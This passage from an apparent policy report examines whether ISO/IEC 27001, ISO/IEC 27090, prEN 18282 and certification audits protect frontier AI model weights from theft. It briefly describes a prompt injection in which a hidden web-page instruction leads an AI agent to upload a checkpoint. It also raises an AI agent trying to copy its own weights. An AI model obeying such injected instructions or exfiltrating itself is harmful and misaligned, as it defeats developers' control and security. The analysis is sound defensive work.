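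But the ISO standards may still cover a subject that has no entry in the table. The guidance on control 7.2 recommends inspecting deliveries for signs of tampering in transit, which covers part of SR-10. Control 6.1 makes screening proportional to the risk, so a company that follows it has to think about which jobs are sensitive, much as PS-2 requires. Anyone using the table to list a developer's weaknesses should check the original text of the standards.

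Entries that do appear can mislead in the opposite direction. Open Security Architecture pairs NIST's control on penetration testing, CA-8, with one Annex A control, 8.34, which is about protecting systems while auditors test them and has almost nothing to do with hiring people to break in. Another entry pairs control 5.18, on granting and reviewing access rights, with NIST's "reference monitor", a tamperproof mechanism that checks every attempt at access and is small enough for experts to analyse completely. A company could review its access rights flawlessly every quarter without having such a mechanism.

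The totals also depend on who does the matching. Open Security Architecture lists ISO counterparts for 223 NIST controls, 60 more than The Art of Service does. The Art of Service's reviewers rejected 342 of the 536 pairs they considered. NIST publishes its own mapping to ISO/IEC 27001 with *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), but warns against treating such tables as proof of equivalence, partly because the analysis "can be subjective".

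High-security measures are often overlooked because of how NIST's catalogue is organised. Many of its controls have optional additions, called enhancements, which make them stricter. For example, AC-3 requires a system to enforce its access rules, and the enhancement AC-3(2) adds approval by two people. Open Security Architecture pairs AC-3 with seven Annex A controls but doesn't assess AC-3(2) separately. It also lists nine ISO counterparts for SC-7, which covers protecting a network's boundary, without separately assessing the enhancement that requires preventing exfiltration. The SL5 draft attaches its bandwidth limit to that enhancement. A reader who looked up AC-3 and SC-7 would find plenty of ISO matches and no sign that two of the most useful protections for weights were missing.

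Even an accurate mapping shows only that controls in the two standards cover the same subjects. The strength of those controls depends on values that both standards mostly leave to the organisation. For example, NIST's control on electromagnetic leakage has three ISO counterparts in the same table. Under the ISO guidance on securing rooms, companies should consider electromagnetic shielding "as appropriate", while the SL5 draft specifies 100 decibels of shielding around the racks that hold the weights. A developer could claim a match whether it had built the shielding or only considered it. A regulator given a mapping as evidence would also need the values behind it, such as the maximum outgoing data rate, the number of people who can copy the weights, and the date of the last test in which someone tried to steal them.

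## What ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European AI standard add

ISO and IEC wrote Annex A for every kind of organisation, so a developer that wants advice on AI has to look elsewhere. ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18282, a draft standard that would support part of the AI Act. Both documents concentrate on attacks that exploit the way AI works, rather than on attacks such as copying a file from a badly protected server.

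### The threats in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate security threats "specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems" throughout those systems' life cycle (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

Clause 5 covers how information security applies to AI, clause 6 the types of attack, and clause 7 the mitigations and how they interact. Annex A maps attacks to life cycle stages and assets. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C covers federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary from the company behind the ISO27001security website, counts at least a dozen threats. Each gets about a page of advice on the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

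The commentary names these threats, which differ greatly in how they could affect weights:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Could it expose the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data or model poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model, perhaps to plant hidden behaviour | Not normally |
| Evasion | Crafts inputs that cause mistakes | Not normally |
| Membership inference | Works out whether the training data included a particular record | No, it exposes training data |
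| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's behaviour | No, it exposes training data |
| Model stealing | Copies or imitates the model | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Slips the model instructions that its operator did not intend | Yes, if the model can reach weight files |
| Output injection | Uses the model's output to attack another program | Yes, if that program can reach weight files |

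Prompt injection deserves more attention from frontier developers than the table might suggest. If a developer lets an AI agent read web pages and run programs on its research network, an attacker could hide an instruction in a web page telling the agent to upload a checkpoint. The agent already has access, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. A developer that has read only Annex A might not consider this attack.

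Some conventional attacks also take a special form in AI. A model file can contain malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) calls this a model deserialization attack. A researcher who downloads a public model to compare it with the company's own could let an intruder into the network where the company keeps its checkpoints. Many security teams may not think of a model as something that can contain malicious code.

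The emphasis on the life cycle also helps. A developer whose certificate covers only its commercial products might still use Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 to consider attacks on a model during training. This wouldn't extend the certificate's scope, but the developer would at least know what the certificate doesn't cover.

### Two ways to steal a model

"Model stealing" can mean breaking in to copy the weight files, or querying the model to imitate it. ISO/IEC 27090 apparently covers both. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes its definition of model theft from the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and marks its changes. Under that definition, the attacker copies the model, or enough of it, "through direct access" or by supplying inputs and observing the outputs. The wording of ISO/IEC 27090 may have changed before publication, but IsecT's summary of the published edition still includes theft of "the model itself".

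Stealing a model's weight files and training an imitation on its answers call for different defences. Encrypting the files and vetting staff don't stop a paying customer from collecting answers. Suppose an attacker needs 10 billion tokens of answers to train a useful imitation. If the developer limits each account to 10 million tokens a day, one account would need almost three years, but 100 accounts would need only ten days. The developer therefore has to spot accounts that belong to the same attacker. Neither the limit nor the account checks affect a thief who copies the weight files, because that thief never sends a query.

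The results also differ, since an imitation may be good at some tasks and poor at others, while a copy of the weights has all the abilities of the original model. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open project that publishes free guidance on AI security, adds that attackers can use a copied model to search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, without meeting the developer's rate limits or monitoring. They can then use those inputs against the original.

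The two attacks are easy to confuse because their names overlap. CEN-CENELEC's draft lists "model theft", "model exfiltration", "model stealing attack" and "model extraction attack" as names for the same thing. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* separates the two attacks, using "model exfiltration" for stealing a model through normal use and treating a break-in as a direct leak. Security engineers use "exfiltration" for taking any data out of a network without permission. A developer could therefore honestly tell a regulator that it has dealt with model exfiltration when it has only limited how many questions a customer can ask.

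### How guidance enters an audit

A company cannot meaningfully be certified to ISO/IEC 27090, because the standard contains advice and no requirements. IsecT quotes its objective as identifying "recommended measures". An auditor can record a failure if a developer doesn't keep a Statement of Applicability, which ISO/IEC 27001 requires, but not if it ignores a recommendation in ISO/IEC 27090.

The guidance can still affect an audit if the developer brings it into its management system. Suppose a security team reads the advice on model stealing and adds "competitor imitates our model through the API" to its risk assessment. To treat the risk, the team monitors for groups of accounts that send similar queries. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 allows controls from any source, so the team lists this one in its Statement of Applicability. An auditor can then ask to see the monitoring and the record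 of what happened after the last alert.

ISO/IEC 27090 can prompt a developer to write a control, but it can't oblige the developer to write a demanding one. How much the auditor can check depends on the wording. One engineer glancing at a chart would satisfy "We monitor API use for signs of model theft." The auditor would have something specific to test if the control said "Within 24 hours, we investigate every group of accounts that together exceed 50 million tokens a day."

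The publication of ISO/IEC 27090 probably makes it harder for a frontier developer to leave model theft out of its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 27001 requires risk assessments to produce valid results, and a good auditor would now ask why the assessment omitted a threat described in the same family of standards. The developer could answer that it had considered the threat and accepted the risk, which ISO/IEC 27001 permits.

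So a developer's claim to "follow ISO/IEC 27090" means little unless following it led the developer to add entries to its risk assessment. A regulator could check for these by comparing the developer's risk assessments from before and after October 2026.

### Insiders and other omissions

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 27090 is that it deals with outside attackers and largely leaves out insiders. IsecT says the standard is concerned with deliberate attacks by "motivated and capable adversaries" and mostly disregards accidents and threats from within the organisations that develop and use AI. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* (2026) criticised the final draft for the same reason in June.

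This is a serious omission for protecting weights, because researchers need some access to checkpoints to do their jobs. Advice written for AI developers could help with difficult cases, such as how to let a researcher study a model's internals without being able to take a copy of the weights.

A developer that combines the two standards still has some protection against insiders, because ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls on screening, access and monitoring. It is reasonable for ISO/IEC 27090 not to repeat them, since dishonest employees are a problem for every company and belong in the general standard. That argument is weaker for an AI agent that tries to copy its own weights. Ordinary businesses have not had to worry about that threat, so there was no reason to include it in the general standard.

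CEN-CENELEC's draft has a similar limitation because it defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An employee of the developer may not count as a third party, and the developer's own model does not.

IsecT also complains in its June post that the standard underrepresents harm beyond the organisation that owns the AI system. A developer that counted only its own losses under ISO/IEC 27001 would therefore find little reason in ISO/IEC 27090 to count anyone else's.

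IsecT suspects that the standard's focus on detection implies that security controls cannot respond to an attack nobody has detected. That is generally true of active responses, such as closing an attacker's account, but not of passive controls, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data.

These are the views of a single commentator, who also concedes that AI changes faster than a committee can write standards. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) notes that the final draft cites more than 100 other documents on subjects it doesn't cover in depth, so a reader could follow the references to better advice on insiders.

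### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to their members for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than scheduled. Comments closed on 6 July in Serbia, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), and on 15 July in Germany, according to DIN (2026). The standard's public listing still shows it at this consultation stage, called the enquiry, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, though that date may slip given the earlier delay. The draft is not yet a harmonised standard, so following it gives a developer no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

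The draft also addresses a different duty from the one that covers frontier models. It supports Article 15(5), on the cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants, while the duty to protect models with systemic risk is in Article 55. A frontier developer may use the draft voluntarily, since its first principle lets developers apply it to other AI systems, but its measures are designed for products in particular uses.

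In some respects the draft is more useful than ISO/IEC 27090. It is a set of specifications, so an assessor could check a provider against it. Clause 10 covers five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. For each, it groups measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to or resolve an attack, or limit its effects. Clause 11 covers testing, including red-team attacks and criteria for acceptable results. The draft also defines model weights and has a mandatory annex on AI-specific assets, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 leaves each organisation to identify its own assets.

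The draft European standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The lack of such criteria is the most obvious gap in ISO/IEC 27001, but the draft's criteria concern AI-specific vulnerabilities. Its contents list includes a clause on what testers should assume an attacker knows, but none that grades attackers by their resources, as RAND does. Resources matter because an intelligence service may know no more about a model's internals than a criminal does, yet it can spend years recruiting an engineer, which the criminal can't. Providers can also use an alternative where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided they justify it in their technical documentation.

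The most important sentence for weight theft is in the introduction to ISO/IEC 27090, which says that conventional security for the infrastructure supporting AI systems remains applicable but is "outside the scope of this document". *prEN 18282* (2026), the project page from the German standards body DIN, likewise describes the draft European standard as covering AI systems and not conventional cybersecurity.

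The draft's definitions don't quite agree. A confidentiality attack can involve extracting a model's parameters, but a note adds that such attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". An intruder who copies files from a storage server doesn't exploit the model's outputs, and calling the server's login page an interface would stretch the word. Yet the draft classes all model theft as a confidentiality attack, including theft through direct access. The committee could fix this before publication. Until then, a provider could reasonably read the measures against confidentiality attacks as covering only attacks made through queries, because the server is out of scope in any case.

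prEN 18282 mentions the information security management system (ISMS) only in Annex B, which is informative and so imposes no obligations. The three recommendations there, on a single page, are to have an AI management system, to follow good software engineering practice, and to include AI in the ISMS. The draft also has no normative references (other standards that its users must apply). A provider could therefore conform to it without following ISO/IEC 27001 or any other general security standard.

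### Where a break-in is left

Suppose a criminal buys an administrator's password, logs in to a storage server and copies a checkpoint. Protecting that server is a matter of conventional security, which the introduction to prEN 18282 leaves to "applicable ICT cybersecurity standards and established cybersecurity practices". A developer who turns to ISO/IEC 27001 will find controls for passwords, access and monitoring, but that standard lets the developer decide which attackers the controls should stop, so neither document sets a required level of protection for the server.

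For an ordinary high-risk system this may not matter much. The main danger from software that ranks job applicants is manipulation, and a stolen copy would mostly hurt its owner. The draft's introduction accordingly focuses on resilience against attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A thief who copies a frontier model alters none of these, since the original keeps working as before.

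The division of labour also has a good justification, because if every AI standard had its own rules on passwords, companies would have to reconcile them, and some would conflict. CEN and CENELEC have separate committees for AI and for cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity committee already had the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Leaving break-ins to that committee is sensible provided that its standards set a suitable level of protection, but ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't set one.

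ISO/IEC 27090 probably makes much the same division. Its definition of model theft seems to include break-ins, but its scope is limited to threats specific to AI, and according to ISO's abstract, as IsecT reproduces it, "established cybersecurity practices remain essential". OWASP's guidance is another clue, because OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reports that the project contributed 70 pages to each of the two standards. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* sensibly recommends protecting model parameters during development by adding them to "the existing security management system", which is the kind of system ISO/IEC 27001 covers, with measures such as encryption, staff screening and virus scanning.

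Under this division, some of the best protections for weights, such as limits on outgoing data and confidential computing, could be overlooked because they use conventional methods for a purpose specific to AI. An expert on AI attacks might consider both to be infrastructure, and a general security auditor might never have heard of either being used for weights.

### ENISA's case for general standards

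ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published the best official argument for relying on general standards. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) argues that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can mitigate many of the risks AI faces, if organisations have guidance on applying them. It reasons that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can protect AI.

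They give data poisoning as an example. Quality standards already deal with data manipulation, but a reader might not realise that poisoning is a form of it. Guidance that made the connection would let companies use measures they already have. On this view, most of the problem is that existing standards don't explain how they apply to AI, and ISO/IEC 27090 supplies some of the explanation that was missing in 2023.

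The argument seems to suit stolen weights particularly well, because weights are files and companies have protected files for decades. ENISA's table of attacks separates queries that explore a model from "model disclosure", in which parameter values leak through human error or a third party with weak security. Ordinary controls address both causes. The table doesn't include theft of the parameters by a state, although ENISA warns in a footnote that attacks not specific to AI could do even more severe damage.

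Applied to frontier models, the argument holds for some threats much better than for others:

| Threat | How well general standards plus guidance fit |
|---|---|
| Accidental leak by an employee or supplier | Well, since ordinary access and supplier controls address the cause |
| Criminal with a stolen password | Well, if the controls apply wherever the developer keeps weights |
| Data poisoning | Partly, since tracing where data came from remains difficult |
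| Imitation through queries | Partly, since the attacker may be a customer with a valid account |
| Evasion | Partly, since researchers are still developing reliable defences |
| Theft by a leading state | Poorly, since neither the standard nor the guidance requires a sufficient strength |

Bezombes and colleagues point out that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 is "at organisation level, not at system level", and that choosing suitable measures requires an analysis of the particular system. A company can have good overall security without having worked out how someone would steal a particular model. They also note that AI can include hardware and infrastructure, which need their own guidance, and that standards can't settle questions that researchers are still working on.

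The report also predates the duty it might now help to interpret. It examined the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no special rules for general-purpose models. Bezombes and colleagues asked whether existing standards covered the right subjects and concluded that they broadly did, with added guidance, which still seems correct. Their report gives no reason to think that better guidance would also show whether a company's defences could stop an intelligence service.

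### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but not to ISO/IEC 27090. Several AI developers have been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. It helps protect weights mostly indirectly. The developer's records are more likely to include the harm that a stolen model could do to society, and the certified scope may be broader, as it is at OpenAI.

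ISO/IEC 42001 does little to specify how model weights should be protected. A web guide titled *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's 38 reference controls as governance-oriented, with no technical claims an outsider could test, and notes that the standard leaves security controls to ISO/IEC 27001. A developer could therefore hold both certificates while protecting its weights only against criminals.

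## What certification auditors check and how certified organisations have fared

A developer writes its own risk criteria and chooses its own controls, so the value of its certificate depends heavily on how closely an outside auditor examines them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for those that certify information security. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 appeared in March 2024, and according to the German certification company TÜV NORD, certification bodies have had to use only that edition since 31 March 2026.

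### From the first documents to the yearly visit

The initial audit has two stages. In Stage 1, which is mostly reading, the auditors collect the documents that ISO/IEC 27001 requires, work out how the company assesses and treats its risks, and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. They put their findings in writing, and the company gets time to fix problems before they return.

Hong Kong's accreditation body, HKAS, assesses certification bodies using its *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025), which follows ISO/IEC 27006-1 clause by clause. In stage 2, auditors visit the company's sites to confirm that it keeps to "its own policies, objectives and procedures". They also compare the Statement of Applicability with the risk assessment and determine whether controls are "actually implemented and effective as a whole".

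So auditors check a developer's practice as well as its paperwork. If its procedures require two people to approve every export of weights, auditors can object to exports that only one person approved. They can also question the risk assessment, because the developer has to demonstrate that the assessment is "relevant and adequate" for the system within the scope. A developer that included its training clusters in the scope but left weights out of the assessment would struggle to demonstrate this.

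But the auditors judge effectiveness against the company's own objectives. HKAS's additional rules require certification bodies to ensure that the level of risk a client accepts suits its business objectives. The developer in the earlier example served its business objectives by rejecting a security measure, because doing so saved it €250 million a year, even though the measure had a net benefit to everyone of €1 billion.

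When auditors find that a company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021) from PAB, the Philippine accreditation body, shows that each nonconformity must cite a specific requirement and the evidence for the failure. An auditor who thinks a foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's weights cannot record that as a nonconformity without a requirement to cite, and ISO/IEC 27001 provides none unless the developer has set itself the goal of stopping theft by states.

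Nonconformities can be major or minor. A major one affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The company has to correct it before it can get a certificate, and if the certification body can't verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, the body must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it, so it can receive its certificate while known weaknesses remain. A few accounts with unapproved access to checkpoints would be a more worrying weakness than a late training record.

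The auditors then return at least once in each calendar year until the renewal audit. The first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. They have to review some subjects at every visit, including changes to the controls, but can spread others over several visits. If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certification body can normally maintain the certificate without a separate review. Frontier developers can change a lot between visits. For example, a new data centre could hold weights for months before the next visit.

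Auditors also examine how a company keeps track of its legal obligations, but PAB warns in its checklist that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". A developer could satisfy the auditors by listing Article 55 of the AI Act among its obligations and regularly reviewing its compliance. The auditors would not decide whether its cybersecurity was legally "adequate".

### Naming another standard on the certificate

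Under ISO/IEC 27006-1, a developer's certificate can mention a stricter set of controls, such as NIST SP 800-53. The certificate must then state that the developer used that set only to consider which controls to include or exclude, and that the auditors did not assess conformity with it. Watkins (2024), who co-edited the new edition, describes this as one of its main changes in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*.

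An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that named the draft SL5 standard would show that the developer had compared its controls with the draft, but the developer might have adopted all of the draft's measures or rejected most of them with reasons. The same applies to Annex A. HKAS notes that a company can be certified even if none of its necessary controls come from that list.

### How long the auditors have

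ISO/IEC 27006-1 bases audit time on the number of people working within the certified scope. IT Governance's *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, a consultancy's price guide, reproduces the table from the 2015 edition. These are some of its rows:

| People in scope | Days for the initial audit | Minimum days |
|---|---|---|
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9.1 |
| 276–425 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 1,176–1,550 | 19.5 | 13.6 |

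A developer with 1,500 people in scope would therefore get 19.5 days of one auditor's work, or at least 13.6 if the certification body had grounds for a shorter audit. A team of four could finish in a week. The 2024 edition changed some of the rules for calculating audit time but probably kept the basic figures. An example in European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, for multisite (C.6)* (2024) uses 13 days for 150 people and 10 for 50, the same as in the old table.

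In that time, auditors working eight-hour days could spend only about 1 hour and 40 minutes on each of the 93 controls in Annex A, even if they did nothing else. They have less than that because they must also cover clauses 4 to 10 and write a report. At the daily rates of €400 to €1,250 that IT Governance estimates, the whole audit would cost about €8,000 to €24,000.

RAND's OC4 category, which covers a leading cyber power's standard operations, assumes 100 people working for a year. At 220 working days each, that is 22,000 person-days, more than a thousand times as many as the auditors get. Auditors can ask to see things that a spy has to steal, so the comparison somewhat overstates their disadvantage, but nobody could expect them to find every weakness that such an operation would.

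Headcount is also a strange measure of how hard it is to audit an AI developer. An audit limited to a commercial product might cover 300 people and take 15 days. Adding 1,200 researchers and engineers, along with the training clusters and every checkpoint, would add only 4.5 days to the basic figure. Freelancers count if they work within the scope, according to *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, a summary of the changes by the security company usd. AI agents presumably don't, because the table counts people, so a developer could give thousands of agents access to its research network without increasing the basic audit time.

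Certification bodies can correct for this. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 they have to consider the client's complexity, its technology, any outsourcing and the risks of its activities, all of which should make a frontier developer's audit longer. However, Watkins explains that the new edition allows a lower minimum audit time than before where many people in scope perform identical activities. This makes sense for a call centre but probably wouldn't apply to many AI researchers.

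Extra sites don't necessarily add much audit time either. In European Accreditation's example, a company with 50 people at each of three sites needs 13 audit days if the calculation uses the total headcount of 150, and 30 if it treats each site separately. Certification bodies normally use the total, though they may add up the separate figures if they document a good reason, and a data centre where 40 technicians look after a hundred thousand accelerators would be one.

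### Asking, watching and reading

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors' methods of gathering evidence include interviewing people, observing their work and reading records. ISO/IEC 27006-1 has an annex on reviewing the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, and Watkins says it indicates where auditors might also use system testing or visual inspection. System testing can be as simple as looking up a setting on a screen. According to ISO's contents list (2024), this annex is only informative, whereas the annex on audit time is binding.

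Neither standard requires auditors to attack the client's systems or to test the security of its chips. An auditor could still learn something useful about each of these protections:

| Developer's claim | What an auditor could readily check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve every export of weights | Whether ten past exports each have two approvals | Whether an intruder could forge an approval |
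| Hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second | The design, the setting and the installed device | Whether the data has another way out |
| The host computer cannot read an accelerator's memory | Whether the feature is switched on | Whether a specialist could defeat it |
| Everyone with access has passed a background check | Whether the access list matches the screening records | Whether one of those people works for a foreign state |

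The checks in the middle column would catch a lot of carelessness. Those in the last column need penetration testers or counter-intelligence officers. A developer can hire penetration testers and give the auditors their report, but the auditors then depend on the testers' skill and on what the developer let them try.

IsecT is more critical, writing that certification auditors have "only a passing interest" in the risks and controls that a company manages. This seems inconsistent with the rule that auditors must determine whether controls work, but it is more plausible for a team with less than two hours per control. ISO and IEC have separate guidance for examining controls in more depth. iTeh Standards' *Guidelines for the assessment of information security controls* describes this guidance as covering technical assessment, but against the organisation's own "established information security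 requirements". A more technical audit of this kind could show that a developer's data limit works as specified, but not whether the specification was strict enough.

### Sampling, withheld records and notice

Auditors look at a sample of the evidence. They must tell the client at the closing meeting that this introduces uncertainty, and state in their report that they relied on sampling.

Suppose 1,500 employees are supposed to log in with hardware security keys, but 40 have exemptions that should have ended months ago. If the auditors check 25 accounts at random, they have about a 51% chance of missing all 40. If they check 100, the chance falls to 6%. Sampling is therefore quite good at finding widespread carelessness. But if only one account has an improper exemption, which could be enough for an attacker, the auditors would miss it 98% of the time with a sample of 25 and 93% with a sample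 of 100.

Auditors can also sample sites if all of them run under one centrally managed system. They choose sites partly by judgement and partly at random, considering differences in size, complexity, past incidents and other factors. The most valuable rule for protecting weights is that auditors must visit every site "subject to significant risks" before the company is certified. A data centre that stores a frontier model's checkpoints should count as one, but that depends on how the auditors and the developer rate the risk of theft, and the developer has a reason to rate it low.

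The client can also ask to withhold confidential or sensitive records from the auditors. The certification body then decides whether it can adequately audit the system without them, and if it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. An AI developer might well ask to withhold the detailed design of its weight storage. It would have a decent reason, because an intelligence service might find it easier to steal a description of the developer's defences from the auditors than from the developer. According to HKAS's checklist, ISO/IEC 27006-1 only recommends that certification bodies run an information security management system of their own. A regulator should still ask which records the auditors did not see.

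The new edition gives certification bodies more freedom to audit remotely. They no longer need their accreditation body's approval if remote work exceeds 30% of the planned time on site, according to IAF (2024), then the international association of accreditation bodies. They now have to analyse the risks beforehand and record how much of the audit they did remotely. Video is probably as good as meeting in person for interviewing a manager, but it is a poor way to check physical security, such as whether the door of a server cage has been left open.

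The certification body agrees the audit dates with the client in advance and names the auditors, and the client may object to any of them. A guide, often one of the client's employees, normally accompanies each auditor. Advance notice gives a developer time to put things in order, which is mostly good, but it also means the auditors see the company at its best.

### Who the auditors are

Every ISO/IEC 27001 auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, practical experience of information technology and security, and at least ten days of supervised on-site auditing within the past five years. A lead auditor must have taken an active part in at least three audits of information security management systems. The 2015 edition also set minimum periods of work experience, such as four years in information technology. The 2024 edition dropped these, according to the certification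 company Royalcert, and certification bodies now judge how much experience is sufficient.

An audit team must also understand the client's technology and the security risks of its industry. Read strictly, this requirement should prevent someone who has only audited payroll companies from auditing a frontier developer alone. The team can bring in a technical expert, such as a chip designer, to work under an auditor's supervision. The expert's hours don't count towards the required audit time, so the auditors would still have the full 19.5 days for the rest of the audit. The developer would presumably pay for the extra work.

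No rule requires the audit team to include anyone with experience of confidential computing, electromagnetic shielding or foreign intelligence services. The certification body decides what expertise the team needs based on the client's activities and the scope of the certification. If the scope describes a chat service for businesses, the body will probably look for people who know about cloud software, and they may audit that service well.

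### The client chooses and pays

A developer chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to another. An auditor who is much stricter than competitors therefore risks losing a frontier AI company, which is a prestigious client.

To limit this conflict of interest, the rules bar certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems. A body that has carried out a client's internal audits must wait two years before certifying that client, and employees who have advised a client must wait two years before taking part in its certification. Auditors may point out weaknesses but may not recommend specific solutions, since they could end up auditing their own advice. The people who audit a client cannot also decide whether to certify it.

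Accreditation bodies also supervise certification bodies by reviewing their procedures, records and staff, and can send representatives to observe audits. HKAS also requires certification bodies to evaluate every auditor's performance on site at least once every three years. These checks should catch incompetence and blatant favouritism. They are less likely to catch an auditor who leaves out a question he could have asked, because the accreditation body also sees only a sample.

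There is good experimental evidence that paying auditors differently changes what they report, although it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the ordinary system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

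The experiment doesn't show that ISO/IEC 27001 auditors are dishonest. The ordinary auditors in Gujarat were supervised less closely than accredited certification bodies are supposed to be, and many seem to have invented their readings. Leniency could still be harder to detect in a security audit than in a pollution audit, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, but no instrument can measure whether a risk assessment is "adequate".

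### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower made much more serious accusations against Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating compliance work. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the American security research firm IANS, reports that the whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. IANS treats the accusations as unproven, and adds that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

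Even if every accusation were true, it would not follow that accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are generally worthless. Companies often list several kinds of evidence side by side, and they have different safeguards:

| Evidence | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body, which an accreditation body supervises |
| Unaccredited ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body without that supervision |
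| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm, which works under its own profession's rules |
| Security questionnaire | Usually the company itself |

An unaccredited certificate can look almost identical to an accredited one, but IT Governance warns that it has no official standing. A regulator can fairly easily accept only accredited certificates and confirm them with the body that issued them, which would exclude auditors who simply sell certificates. But accreditation would not ensure that the evidence a client uploaded was genuine. Compliance software can produce a policy, a training record and a risk assessment in an afternoon, and an auditor has only 1 hour and 40 minutes per control to find out whether anyone in the company has read them.

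### Does certification prevent breaches?

Comparing the breach records of certified and uncertified companies would give results that are difficult to interpret, because companies choose whether to seek a certificate. Those that do may already have better security, or more money to spend on it. They may also be larger, hold more valuable data and attract more attackers.

Better security can even make a company's record look worse, because it finds breaches that others miss. Take these invented figures:

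| | Certified companies | Uncertified companies |
|---|---|---|
| Suffer a breach each year | 4% | 6% |
| Share of breaches that they notice | 75% | 40% |
| Report a breach each year | 3% | 2.4% |

The certified companies are safer, but a researcher who counted reported breaches would conclude the opposite.

Studies of other kinds of security and certification suggest that these worries are justified. Angst, Block and colleagues examined more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013 in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They used characteristics such as size, age and ownership to separate hospitals that had probably built security into their daily work from those that had adopted it for appearances. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It was less effective in hospitals that had adopted security for appearances,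 where breaches became more likely.

The hospitals were not seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and the researchers inferred symbolic adoption from the type of hospital rather than from observing staff. But the finding fits what one would expect of a management standard. Two developers might have the same policies and certificate, even if only one has engineers who follow the policies when a deadline is approaching.

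Certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a well-known site does. The effect is probably weaker for ISO/IEC 27001, because it requires much more work than the TRUSTe seal did, which should discourage some of the worst applicants.

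Research on company performance has a similar problem. Even if certified companies become more profitable, this may only be because large customers refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate. The extra profit would be a good commercial reason to get certified, but it would be little evidence that the company's secrets are safe.

A well-designed study could overcome many of these problems, for example by following the same companies before and after certification. But it would mostly measure the effect on ordinary crime and mistakes, because these cause most of the breaches that companies report. A finding that certification halves such breaches would be a strong argument for certifying AI developers, though it would give little evidence of how well certification protects against a well-funded state operation.

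### Three breaches at certified companies

The three well-documented cases below show what can go wrong at a company that auditors have visited. In all three, the attackers worked for states. Individual cases can't show how often certification fails. SGS counts more than 96,700 certificates, so even if only 1% of the holders had a breach each year, there would be almost a thousand cases to choose from.

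Francine McKenna reported for *MarketWatch* in December 2017 that EY CertifyPoint, which also certifies Google, had certified the information security of the American credit agency Equifax under ISO/IEC 27001. Earlier that year, intruders had stolen the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax. They got in through a flaw in web software for which a fix had been available for two months. Equifax took another two and a half months to notice them, partly because an expired digital certificate had stopped a device from inspecting encrypted traffic. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft.

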